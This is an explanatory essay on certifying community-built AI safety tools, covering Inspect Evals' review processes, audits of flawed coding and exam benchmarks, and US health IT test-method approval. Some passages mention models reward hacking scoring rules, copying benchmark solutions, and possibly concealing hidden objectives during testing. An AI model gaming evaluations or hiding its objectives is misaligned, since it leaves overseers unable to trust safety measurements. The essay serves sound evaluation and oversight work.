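# Regulatory certification of community-built AI safety tools, and public registries of what is approved

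## What it means to certify a safety tool that a community built

AI safety tools are software, test sets and written methods that make AI systems safer or measure how safe they are. Companies sell some of them, but volunteers, university researchers, foundations and public institutes write many others in the open, where anyone can read and use the code. An open tool is community-built when its contributors come from more than one organisation. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a stated version of something meets stated requirements. Its vocabulary developed around manufactured goods, which usually have one maker and a model number, whereas community-built software often has no single maker and can change from week to week.

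The tools come in several kinds. An evaluation framework is software that sends tasks to an AI model, collects the answers and scores them. One example is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute started and outside developers contribute to. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance publishes one called ForesightSafety Bench. A guard model is an AI model that screens another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. WildGuard is an open example that also looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. Some of these tools fit the definition of community-built less well than others, since a single institute can publish a benchmark that many outsiders run but none edit.

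Suppose that a dozen volunteers in several countries maintain an open-source classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, in this case terrorist propaganda and everything else. No company or foundation backs it. A video site and a discussion forum use it to check what their users upload. A chatbot company uses it to check the chatbot's answers before users see them, so there it works as a guard model. The volunteers publish a new release about once a month. A lawyer at the forum asks whether the regulator has approved the classifier, and the answer depends on what "the classifier" refers to.

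### Four things an authority can approve

ISO and IEC, the two bodies that write most international technical standards, set out the field's standard vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020). The document defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, process, data set, claim, person or organisation. Four objects matter for AI safety tools.

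An authority can approve a test method, which is the procedure, software and data used to check whether a system meets a requirement. If the volunteers also published a few thousand labelled posts and a scoring script, a regulator could accept that package as a fair way to measure any propaganda filter. US health regulators run a programme that accepts test methods from outside government. Approving a method does not establish how well any particular filter scores, including the volunteers' own.

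A regulator can certify that a protective tool, here a propaganda classifier, catches at least a stated share of propaganda with no more than a stated share of false alarms. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has a similar scheme for detection tools.

A regulator can instead approve an assessor, such as a laboratory or auditing firm, and let that body judge tools and systems. California's SB 813 takes this approach with AI auditors. Finally, a regulator can approve the finished product that contains the tool, such as a chatbot service with the classifier inside it.

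These approvals do not carry over from one object to another. Suppose a regulator approves the classifier at its default sensitivity, and the forum then lowers the sensitivity because users complain about wrongly blocked posts. The code has not changed, but the forum now lets through propaganda that the classifier would have blocked at the default setting. Likewise, approving a laboratory does not approve the tools it tests, since a competent laboratory may test a tool and correctly report that it is bad.

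Policy documents do not always cover all four. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying the people who assess AI, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It put certification of AI products outside its scope, so the forum's lawyer would learn nothing about the classifier from any of the three. The government chose to start with the people because it judged the market not yet mature enough for the other two. Process certification comes closest to approving a test method, but it covers how a provider works.

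### Attestation, certification, accreditation, registration

Attestation is the broadest of these terms and means a signed statement about a tool's properties, made by its developers or by someone else. ISO/IEC adds that the statement must rest on a decision that the object being assessed has been shown to meet its requirements, and classifies attestations by who makes them. A statement signed by the volunteers that release 2.3 meets a published accuracy requirement is a declaration, or first-party attestation. The same statement from a laboratory with no stake in the tool is a certification. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that the laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' systems for managing AI, not individual pieces of software.

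UK online safety law uses "accredited" to describe an approved product, whereas the international vocabulary uses it for an approved assessor. According to *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study that the consultancy PUBLIC wrote for Ofcom, section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets the regulator require certain services to use accredited technology. Ofcom, or a person it approves, must have accredited the technology as meeting minimum standards of accuracy in detecting terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse.

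A regulator's own approval of the classifier might not be "certification" in the strict sense. ISO/IEC counts regulators that enforce consumer and public-interest protection among the organisations that represent users, so it classes their assessments as second-party, a category for which it has no special word. The broader definition at the head of this section does include a regulator's approval, because that definition requires only an authorised body. Anyone comparing schemes still has to check whether "certified" refers to the regulator's own judgement or to an independent laboratory's.

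Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes registration as a formal requirement that a person, entity, property or type of good be known to a government agency in order to operate legally. Her proposed register of the most advanced AI models would require developers to disclose what they know about a model, with penalties for fraud or omissions, but would not require the model to pass any test. A registered tool can therefore be a poor one. The disclosures would also be confidential to government. A registry of approvals, by contrast, is a public list kept by an authority, which gives each entry a defined status and can withdraw it. A catalogue is a public list that does not imply that anyone has approved its contents. The classifier's name might appear on a government web page under any of the three.

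### From submission to withdrawal

A full approval has six steps: submission, review, decision, listing, update and withdrawal. At submission, the applicant specifies exactly what they want approved and for which uses. In the example, that might be release 2.3 of the classifier, for English and Arabic text in uploads and chatbot answers. The applicant also hands over the code, the documentation and any test results.

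Review can take two forms. In an audit-based assessment, the reviewer grades the evidence that the developer submits. In independent performance testing, the assessor uses its own data to test the tool. PUBLIC found that a high level of assurance often needs additional technical testing, which takes more time and money because someone has to supply the test data, technical environment, engineers and qualified assessors. ISO/IEC also separates testing from review, which considers whether the tests were suitable and adequate. For example, if a laboratory reports that a classifier caught 95 of every 100 propaganda posts, the reviewer has to ask whether those posts resembled what people upload now or came from an archive several years old.

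The authority decides whether the tool has been shown to meet the requirements. A refusal may mean only that the evidence was insufficient, and PUBLIC advises schemes to give applicants feedback so that they can fix what failed. If the authority approves the tool, it issues its statement and lists the tool with its version, permitted uses and date. The forum's lawyer should note that, according to ISO/IEC, any such statement conveys assurance but does not of itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

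When the volunteers publish release 2.4, the update step determines whether the approval extends to it, lapses, or waits on a new test. ISO/IEC uses the term "surveillance" for systematically repeating assessments to keep a statement valid. Most of the schemes PUBLIC examined also require periodic renewal, often every year.

Withdrawal revokes the statement. Suspension restricts it temporarily and can apply to only part of its scope, so an authority could suspend the classifier's certification for Arabic but not for English. Hadfield sees suspending a model's registration as an off-switch, because if buyers must check that a model is registered, suspension can quickly halt its use. But halting the use of a protective tool that quickly could do harm, since three companies that turn off a flawed filter overnight with no replacement may be less protected than before.

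### The missing applicant and the moving object

Certification assumes an identifiable applicant and a fixed object, and open development tends to supply neither.

Certification requires an applicant to sign the submission, pay the fee, answer the reviewer's questions and respond when a fault appears two years later. The dozen volunteers each wrote part of the classifier, but none of them owns it. One of the three companies could apply, but it would then be vouching for code it does not control, while the other two would benefit from the approval without contributing. A steward could fill the role if one existed. This is a legal entity, often a foundation, that gives an open-source project lasting support without selling it. States have faced a similar problem, and they created the identifiable parties they needed for administration. Hadfield recounts how they made official maps tying plots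 of land to the people who owed tax on them, and how the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames on its population.

The moving object is partly a technical problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate for neural networks that has its limits built in. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a perturbation domain, ε, which is the range of disturbances to the input that the certificate is to cover. The developer then uses statistical tools to verify that

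P(failure, for disturbances within ε) ≤ δ.

The paper's worked example is a car's automatic emergency braking system, which receives a certificate with a defined scope and a clear trigger for re-certification. For the classifier, ε might cover small changes of wording or cropping, and δ might be one missed item in a hundred. The result would apply to only one set of model parameters. If the volunteers retrain the classifier, its failure probability becomes unknown again, even if its name and purpose stay the same. Propagandists also adapt, so an ε that covers their current tricks may miss later ones. The paper leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem, so the method suits a narrow filter better than the chatbot behind it.

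### Whether the two should be joined

One reason to certify a community-built tool is that outsiders can scrutinise it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that cannot support the claim. Open code and open test data largely solve the reproducibility problem, since a rival laboratory or a journalist can run the tests again. But they only make scrutiny possible, and the dozen volunteers may be the only people who have ever read the code closely.

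The more practical benefits of certification are reuse and lower cost. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes a young, fast-growing field in which developers duplicate one another's tools and the tools often do not work together. A credible approval would give companies a reason to adopt and improve the same tool, and one review could replace separate reviews by three companies. But a flaw in the shared tool would then affect all three at once.

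Certification can also add public accountability. At present each company in the example picks its filter privately, and outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's word that the filter works. To approve a tool, a regulator has to settle on requirements, and if it publishes them with its decision, people can dispute both.

The most serious objection to certification is that it can give false assurance. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of a model's behaviour are often good evidence for bounded claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability, but they deny that such tests can show the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. On that reasoning, an authority could sensibly approve a method for measuring how much known propaganda a filter catches, but not a benchmark as proof that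 a chatbot has no hidden objective, however open the benchmark or careful the review.

Official certification can also give a weak method more authority than it deserves. The UK government warned that certifying assurance processes may imply a consensus that does not exist, and cited a World Privacy Forum report as suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. That figure is a reason to have someone review the tools, as well as a reason to worry that a bad one will be approved.

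The burden and delay of certification fall hardest on volunteers. The same roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. The classifier has a new release every month, so at that pace its certificate would cover a version six to twelve releases old. Its dozen volunteers also lack the budgets and staff that those firms had. PUBLIC suggests combining self-assessment with outside checks, which would reduce the burden, but it associates the highest confidence with third-party certification, which is rigorous and inflexible.

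The case for certifying a community-built safety tool seems strongest when the claim about the tool is narrow and measurable, the approval applies to one specific version, and someone other than the volunteers does most of the paperwork.

### Whether any government does this yet

As of 7 October 2026, no publicly known government scheme specifically certifies community-built AI safety tools, though one may exist. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the closest thing to a census. It assessed 24 countries on 130 indicators, using institutional facts as of 31 August 2026. Its indicators cover AI certification or testing schemes and official evaluation programmes, but none covers the certification of safety tools. A "no" in the survey means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. One indicator combines data governance,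 supply-chain security and the governance of open-source ecosystems, and only 5 of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements on it. This makes an overlooked scheme for community-built tools seem unlikely.

Demand for some kind of proof is still growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade body, reports that investors now require assurance evidence and that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. Ofcom's power is the closest match to the example, because the statutory test depends on a tool's accuracy and not on who wrote it. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, the regulator is considering whether to direct certain services to use specific technologies against illegal content, and plans to consult on this.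 If it did so for terrorist propaganda, the forum might have to replace the volunteers' classifier with a tool Ofcom had named, unless someone had put the classifier forward for approval.

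## How open projects check their own safety tools

Without a government scheme, users of a community-built safety tool depend on its developers' own checks. A well-documented example is Inspect, an evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2024. AISI has since accepted code from more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework. METR, which measures what advanced AI models can do, built its testing platform on Inspect, and AISI reports that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect.

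AISI, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute set up a companion collection, Inspect Evals, to supply tests for Inspect to run. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes it as a repository of community-contributed benchmarks. Someone who wants to know how well a model can attack computer systems can install the Cybench benchmark from the collection instead of reviving unmaintained research code.

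Each entry is code that lets Inspect run a benchmark, usually one published elsewhere. The benchmark may contain wrong answers or unfair scoring rules, or the code may run a sound benchmark incorrectly. In either case, the user may see only a plausible but misleading score.

### How contributions used to get in

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe the first eight months of maintaining the repository, which by then held more than 70 evaluations. The three worked at Arcadia Impact and organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. Before coding, a volunteer had to write a plan covering what the evaluation would measure, how it would score answers and how someone could verify it. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. Volunteers then worked in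 pairs and tried each other's implementations on part of the data, while automated tests checked that the code worked.

Maintainers also read run logs to confirm that a leading model, or a person, could complete the tasks. A model scores zero whether it cannot do a task or the software tool it needs is broken, so maintainers cannot tell which happened from the score alone. Logs can also expose reward hacking, in which a model earns points by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task.

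According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, maintainers prefer benchmarks from major AI companies, credible academic groups or well-known evaluation organisations. They generally turn down a benchmark that an individual designed and nobody else has published or adopted. As a result, although volunteers wrote much of the code, the questions and scoring rules mostly came from established institutions.

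Until the rules changed in May 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors of new evaluations to report on whether the benchmark's name, data and scoring were valid. They also had to analyse transcripts from each model they had tested, but could limit this to 100 random samples if there were more. The maintainers recommended using AI agents for this work rather than doing all of it by hand. A human maintainer then read the code before accepting it. The process was largely self-assessment, because contributors supplied most of the evidence for their own evaluations.

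LM Evaluation Harness, another open framework for testing language models, also asks contributors to run tests. First-time contributors must accept a contributor licence agreement, which sets out the project's rights to use their code. Such an agreement might help a project that later applies for certification, but it does not show whether the code is correct.

### Reproducing a published score

In the most important check on an Inspect Evals implementation, a contributor ran a leading model on it, and the score had to fall within 5% of the score from the original code. Abbas and colleagues found that larger gaps were fairly common, because benchmark authors often don't report settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Someone then had to work out whether the gap came from the new implementation, the original code or an unreported setting.

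Cost made this check weaker than it sounds. Contributors were supposed to run the whole benchmark where feasible, but they often used a random subset, with a limit of $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions, that a model's true score on it is 70%, and that a contributor tests 100 of the questions. The standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to stray by chance, is

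√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

If the permitted gap is five percentage points, a perfect implementation will fail the check about one time in four. An implementation with a bug that lowers the model's score by eight points will also pass about one time in four. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

Comparing scores also cannot detect errors in the benchmark itself. An implementation that copies a wrong answer key will still match the published score, and correcting the key may produce a mismatch.

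Chance also enters because a model can answer the same question differently on each run. To decide how many runs are enough, the maintainers took 100 questions and ran each of them ten times. They then compared two quantities. The first is the average variance of a model's score on a single question from one run to the next, E[σᵢ²]. The second is the variance of the average scores between questions, Var(x̄). They looked for a number of runs, K, large enough that

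E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄).

Beyond that point, further runs add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

The same paper recommends a paired analysis for comparing two models, and the method would suit the volunteers' propaganda classifier well. Suppose that release 2.3 catches 900 of 1,000 propaganda posts and release 2.4 catches 915. If a tester treats the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to +4 percentage points, so the new release might be no better. But both releases saw the same posts. Suppose that 2.4 caught 25 posts that 2.3 had missed, and missed 10 that 2.3 had caught. The tester can then take the difference on each post, dᵢ, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences:

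SE = SD(d) / √N.

The interval narrows to about 0.3 to 2.7 points, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement. Readers cannot tell whether the improvement is real from a leaderboard that shows only 90.0% and 91.5%.

### The change to a register

On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals, which by then held more than 120 implementations, stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its *About the Register* gives two reasons why the maintainers could no longer keep everything in one package. Evaluations depended on conflicting versions of other software, so updating one could break another. Requiring thorough quality checks for every submission also discouraged people from contributing, because the checks took so much effort. Helm, an open-source software project, had earlier moved its own collection, which had grown too large, to a central index for much the same reasons.

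Authors now keep an evaluation in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to it. The file must identify an exact commit, which is a permanent snapshot of the code, so that the author's later changes do not silently alter what users run. Inspect Evals automatically checks that the repository and commit exist, that the file has the right format and that the entry is not a duplicate.

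Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, then reviews new entries and significant changes. It checks whether the tasks can run, whether the description matches the code and whether the code contains security risks such as password theft. If Claude blocks an entry, the author can fix the problem or appeal to the maintainers, who can waive the block. Claude does not review updates that change only the reported results, but they still require a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a shared project.

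The old guidance on validity and scoring is no longer mandatory. Most quality checks now inform users and do not prevent an evaluation from being listed. The maintainers say they may add baseline standards later. For now, despite its name, the register is closer to a catalogue with a security check than to a registry of approvals. An entry gives some assurance that the code runs and roughly matches its description, but not that anyone has reproduced the published scores.

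A more informative label is possible. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points to the Association for Computing Machinery's badges, which separately mark research materials as available, reviewed or validated. An Inspect Evals entry would clearly earn the badge for availability, and arguably a modest version of the one for review. Users who want validation have to do it themselves or find someone who has.

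### Reporting and fixing errors

According to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the collection's maintainers now accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a problem can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers use to judge its severity and cause. Logs are sensible evidence because they record what the model did and how the software scored it. But an outsider who already knows how to fix a fault can no longer submit the fix.

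Bug fixes are still welcome under the contribution guide, so the project's documents are slightly inconsistent. The maintainers ask contributors to describe the problem, add tests for any non-trivial change and run the evaluation on a few samples. An AI system initially reviews each change, and contributors can expect a review within a couple of days. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a person must review and test it before submission. The maintainers also ask that a person write any reply to a human reviewer.

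Inspect keeps a public record of repairs. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for a fault in the limits that testers place on an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. Reaching a limit ended the entire test sample when it should have ended only that agent's work. Such a fault can change a score without causing an obvious crash. Users of an older version can check the record to see whether the fault affects them.

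Even a good repair can make scores harder to compare over time. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* therefore gives every task a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect results, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently. In February 2026, for example, maintainers moved MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, from 3-A to 4-B and raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes, which may help models do better work.

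Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example with illustrative scores. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on the old version of a test and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on the new one, but GPT-4o scores 92.0% when rerun on the new version. Part of the apparent difference between the models may therefore come from the change in the test, though all these gaps are within the margin of error. A tester can either rerun the old models on the new version or keep using the old version for new models. A regulator with a fixed pass mark would face the same choice, since a score of 90% may not reflect the same performance on both versions.

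All of this takes staff time. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, lists AISI, METR, the research institute RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the collection's users. Arcadia had asked for the equivalent of 3 full-time staff, but its capacity had fallen from 1.5 to 1.2. It aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its targets more than 80% of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Donors provided the $50,000 it requested. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection.

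The appeal also reports feedback from six AISI staff and two CAISI staff. Some users did not trust the implementations and ran their own checks, duplicating one another's work. They had encountered crashes and silent failures, such as badly configured tools and unnoticed reward hacking. An organisation asking for money has a reason to stress its difficulties, but these complaints are specific and reflect poorly on its own product. The failures matter because, according to Arcadia Impact, people use many of these evaluations in high-stakes work such as testing models before release. CAISI, for example, based its version of Cybench on the public one. Abbas and colleagues had warned that a central collection could spread an error across the whole research community.

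### Errors in widely used benchmarks

Several later audits examined the benchmarks themselves. The best-known audit covers SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark from 2023 whose problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then writes its own repair. Hidden tests check whether the repair works and whether it has broken anything else.

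OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 it hired experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers examined each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified. This review cost more than most volunteer projects could afford, but it still missed many flaws.

In February 2026, OpenAI published the results of a new audit in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, rather than a random sample, and at least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and others checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

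That percentage applies only to the 138 problems audited, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as if it covered the whole benchmark. The auditors chose from problems a model had failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is 16.4% of all 500 problems. The true share could be higher, because the auditors did not examine the other 362. Some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions, which make a problem easier to pass, so OpenAI's selection would tend to leave them out.

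Even a 16.4% share of flawed problems matters a great deal when the best scores are already high. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left about 95 problems unsolved. If most of the 82 flawed problems were among those 95, the benchmark had little left to measure. The same flaws would have been much easier to overlook when the best models solved only a third of the problems.

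A second fault in the benchmark pushed scores in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported that three leading models, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. The problems and solutions had been public for years, and developers had evidently trained their models on some of them, so a high score could reflect memory as well as skill. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that made its rivals look good. That is a reason to want a second opinion, but it does not account for the specific faults the engineers identified.

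OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* gives the number of public tasks as 731, so roughly 220 were broken by that estimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects and were often too strict, too vague or misleading.

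FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found a similar problem outside software. While testing its agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it noticed that some of the exam's answers looked wrong. Its experts reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. A conflict with the literature does not prove that an answer is wrong, and Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later put the error rate at 18% after its own check. Either figure is large for a test whose top scores may differ by a few points.

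None of these benchmarks is fully community-built. SWE-bench Verified used material from open projects, but OpenAI commissioned the review and decided which problems to keep. Scale AI produced SWE-Bench Pro. Humanity's Last Exam drew its questions from many outside contributors, but its organisers controlled the final set. The audits therefore show, if anything, that paid experts and well-funded organisations also let many errors through, not that volunteers do worse work than companies. Volunteer collections can inherit those errors, as Inspect Evals does by faithfully implementing SWE-bench.

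### Whether openness finds errors

Supporters of open tools often claim that many contributors will steadily improve them. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, makes this case for Inspect, and some evidence supports it. An AISI engineer who works on Inspect said that bug reports from users of Inspect Evals had guided the framework's development. An outside programmer, whose project is listed on Manifund as *1 month full-time contributing software to Inspect*, used donations to work on the software full-time, and another organisation later based two of its packages on his work.

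The benchmark audits also depended on openness, since FutureHouse had to be able to read the answer key to check it. But nearly all of these errors came to light because someone used the benchmark heavily, had a stake in the result and found the scores odd, not because a contributor happened to be reading the code. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified when progress on it slowed, about a year and a half after publishing it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Errors in a tool with few users, such as the volunteers' classifier, might go unnoticed for much longer.

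Someone also has to act on an error once it is found. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a critic published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. In the discussion of that post, one reader reported auditing the full set and finding 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The reader had told the project and received no reply. OpenAI didn't withdraw its recommendation until July, about five months after making it. The public could inspect the benchmark throughout, but nobody was obliged to answer complaints about it, and OpenAI's recommendation carried more weight than an audit by an unknown reader.

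People were relying on the scores for more than rankings. OpenAI says it needs accurate measurements for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. A test that rejects working solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error when the question is how much harm the model could do. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, and the two errors may not cancel out.

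*Every benchmark is broken* proposes that benchmark developers borrow more from open-source software. It says they should expect errors on release, let anyone submit a correction, and publish a new version within days. Models would then need to repeat only the corrected tasks. The essay also suggests that conferences require sample data with each benchmark paper so that peer reviewers can check it. These measures take less work than a full certification, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them first. They would still need someone with the time to respond, which was a difficulty for Inspect Evals.

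One drawback of openness is that a public test can end up in the data developers use to train their models. OpenAI has responded by building tests that it does not publish, which protects the answers but prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Abbas and colleagues want a central, trusted procedure for using private test sets, but no standard one exists yet. For sensitive safety research, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that approved independent auditors examine the material in confidence and the researchers publish a summary of the methods and results. This could also work for a hidden answer key if the auditors check the individual answers as well as the procedure that produced them.

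## How a regulator approves a test method written outside government

US health regulators have a formal procedure for approving test methods that outsiders write. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records and similar software. Hospitals and doctors who treat Medicare patients must use certified record software to take part in a programme that raises their payments and spares them cuts, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

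ONC sets the requirements, which it calls certification criteria, and approves the methods for testing whether products meet them. Authorised laboratories test products with those methods, and authorised certification bodies then decide whether to certify the products. ONC's approval of a method only means that laboratories may rely on it.

ONC's *Acceptance and Approval of Non-Governmental Developed Test Procedures, Test Tools* (2015) confirmed that any person or entity may submit a test method, so a company, a university or a group of volunteers could apply. This makes the programme a useful model, even though it deals with storing and exchanging medical data, not AI safety.

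### What ONC looks for

ONC considers whether a method is clearly traceable to one or more ONC requirements. If ONC requires a record system to let an app retrieve a patient's allergies and medications, the applicant has to show which tests check retrieval of each, and how.

The method must also be comprehensive enough for accredited laboratories to use, meaning that it assesses every capability in the requirement. A kit that tested only the allergies would not qualify, however well it tested them.

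Finally, ONC asks whether the developers used an appropriate public comment process while they wrote the method. Applicants must describe any opportunity the public had to comment and how much the developers considered the comments. ONC may also weigh "any other relevant factors," which gives it a good deal of discretion.

None of the named criteria covers how often a method gives the wrong result. ONC could raise error rates as another relevant factor or during a demonstration, but applicants don't routinely have to report them.

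ONC can approve several test methods for the same requirement. It encouraged submissions in 2015 partly because software developers had complained about duplicate testing. Many already had to pass tests to connect to electronic prescribing networks, and they wanted those tests to count towards certification.

### From proposal to trained laboratories

ONC divides the procedure into seven steps:

1. The applicant emails a summary proposal to ONC.
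2. ONC replies with an overview of the process and a worksheet tailored to the proposal.
3. The applicant returns the completed worksheet. ONC reviews it and asks for demonstrations or further information as necessary.
4. ONC staff write an analysis with a recommendation, then a memorandum on which the National Coordinator, who heads the office, approves or rejects the method.
5. ONC and the applicant sign a memorandum of understanding, which defines how the method will operate in practice.
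6. The applicant writes the detailed test procedures and supporting material. ONC reviews and approves them, and updates its public list of certified products.
7. Laboratories and certification bodies take training in the method if they need it.

The National Coordinator decides before the applicant writes the final procedures. This saves a rejected applicant some paperwork, but an approved applicant still has work to do before any laboratory can use the method. The outline gives no deadline for the decision and no way to appeal it.

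Volunteers might find the memorandum of understanding harder to manage than the worksheet. ONC wants the memorandum to ensure "continued alignment and support of the approved test method", so someone has to promise to maintain the method for as long as laboratories depend on it. A steward could make that promise on behalf of a dozen volunteers who could not easily make it themselves.

### What Inferno tests and what a pass means

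Inferno, an open-source test kit for health data interfaces, is the best example of how an approved method works. ONC itself maintains the kit, so it did not come through the route for outsiders, but anyone can read the code, run it and report faults. ONC's *Inferno Redesigned* explains that the office restructured the software partly to make outside contributions easier.

Inferno's main kit tests a requirement known as (g)(10), which says a record system must offer a standard application programming interface (API) that lets other programs request patient data. For example, a patient might use a phone app to fetch test results from a hospital's system. Inferno acts like that app. According to ONC, the kit sends the record system a series of HTTP requests, the kind of message a web browser sends to a website, and examines the replies.

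The kit compares the replies with four published standards. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) defines the format of health data. US Core specifies which of those data American systems have to support. SMART App Launch covers how an app gets permission to see a record, and a standard for bulk data covers exporting many patients' data at once. Each standard has numbered versions, and a system has to support an approved version of each.

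When Inferno requests a fictional patient's record, a reply without a name field fails because US Core requires one. Inferno also checks whether medical codes exist in the official vocabularies. Other organisations hold the copyright in some of these vocabularies, and whoever runs a copy of Inferno can exclude those. If a record contains a code from an excluded vocabulary, Inferno warns the tester that it could not validate the code.

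Developers can practise on synthetic patient data and on ONC's reference server, an example system that meets the requirement. Because Inferno is open source, they can also run it on their own computers, and other organisations can host copies. This proved useful in October 2025, when a US government shutdown blocked access to ONC's testing infrastructure. Health Samurai's *Free ONC (g)(10) Test Kit available during government shutdown* (2025) announced that the company, which sells health software, would host a free public copy.

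A pass means the system gave acceptable replies to a particular set of requests in a controlled environment. ONC warns that its test methods evaluate only "a limited subset of the product's required capabilities", but a certified product must meet every requirement that applies to it. Inferno also cannot check whether the data are true, so a record that lists the wrong allergy can still be correctly formatted.

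The meaning of a pass can also change over time. ONC removed a step on how systems respond to an invalid launch request from an app, according to the revision history of its (g)(10) procedure. Two products with the same certification may therefore have faced slightly different tests.

A developer can also tailor software to any test whose contents it knows in advance. In a 2017 case that did not involve Inferno, the US Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records, had done this with a certification test. The department said the company typed the 16 drug codes used in the test directly into its software instead of enabling the software to retrieve any drug code from a full database. The company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle this and other allegations.

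### The outside methods that ONC approved

A January 2011 rule allowed ONC to approve test methods written by outsiders, but ONC did not approve one from industry until June 2017. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that assesses health care, wrote that method to test software that calculates measures of care quality. ONC's *A First Step to Diversify the Certification Program’s Testing Portfolio* (2017) reports that every tool in the programme until then had government support. NCQA also intended to become an authorised laboratory, so that a developer could use one set of test results for both federal certification and NCQA's own programmes.

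Two months later ONC announced a much larger aim, which was for industry to develop and maintain as many of the programme's test tools as possible within five years, in place of taxpayer-funded ones. ONC had been giving its tools away, and it warned that the change could bring new fees. It also suggested that an outside tool might become the only approved method for some requirements.

Some government testing tools did move to outside bodies. Health IT Answers' *What's Happening at the ONC* (2018) reported that in August 2018 the tool for testing electronic prescribing moved from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, to the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP), which writes the industry's prescribing standards. NCPDP took over a government tool rather than submitting one of its own.

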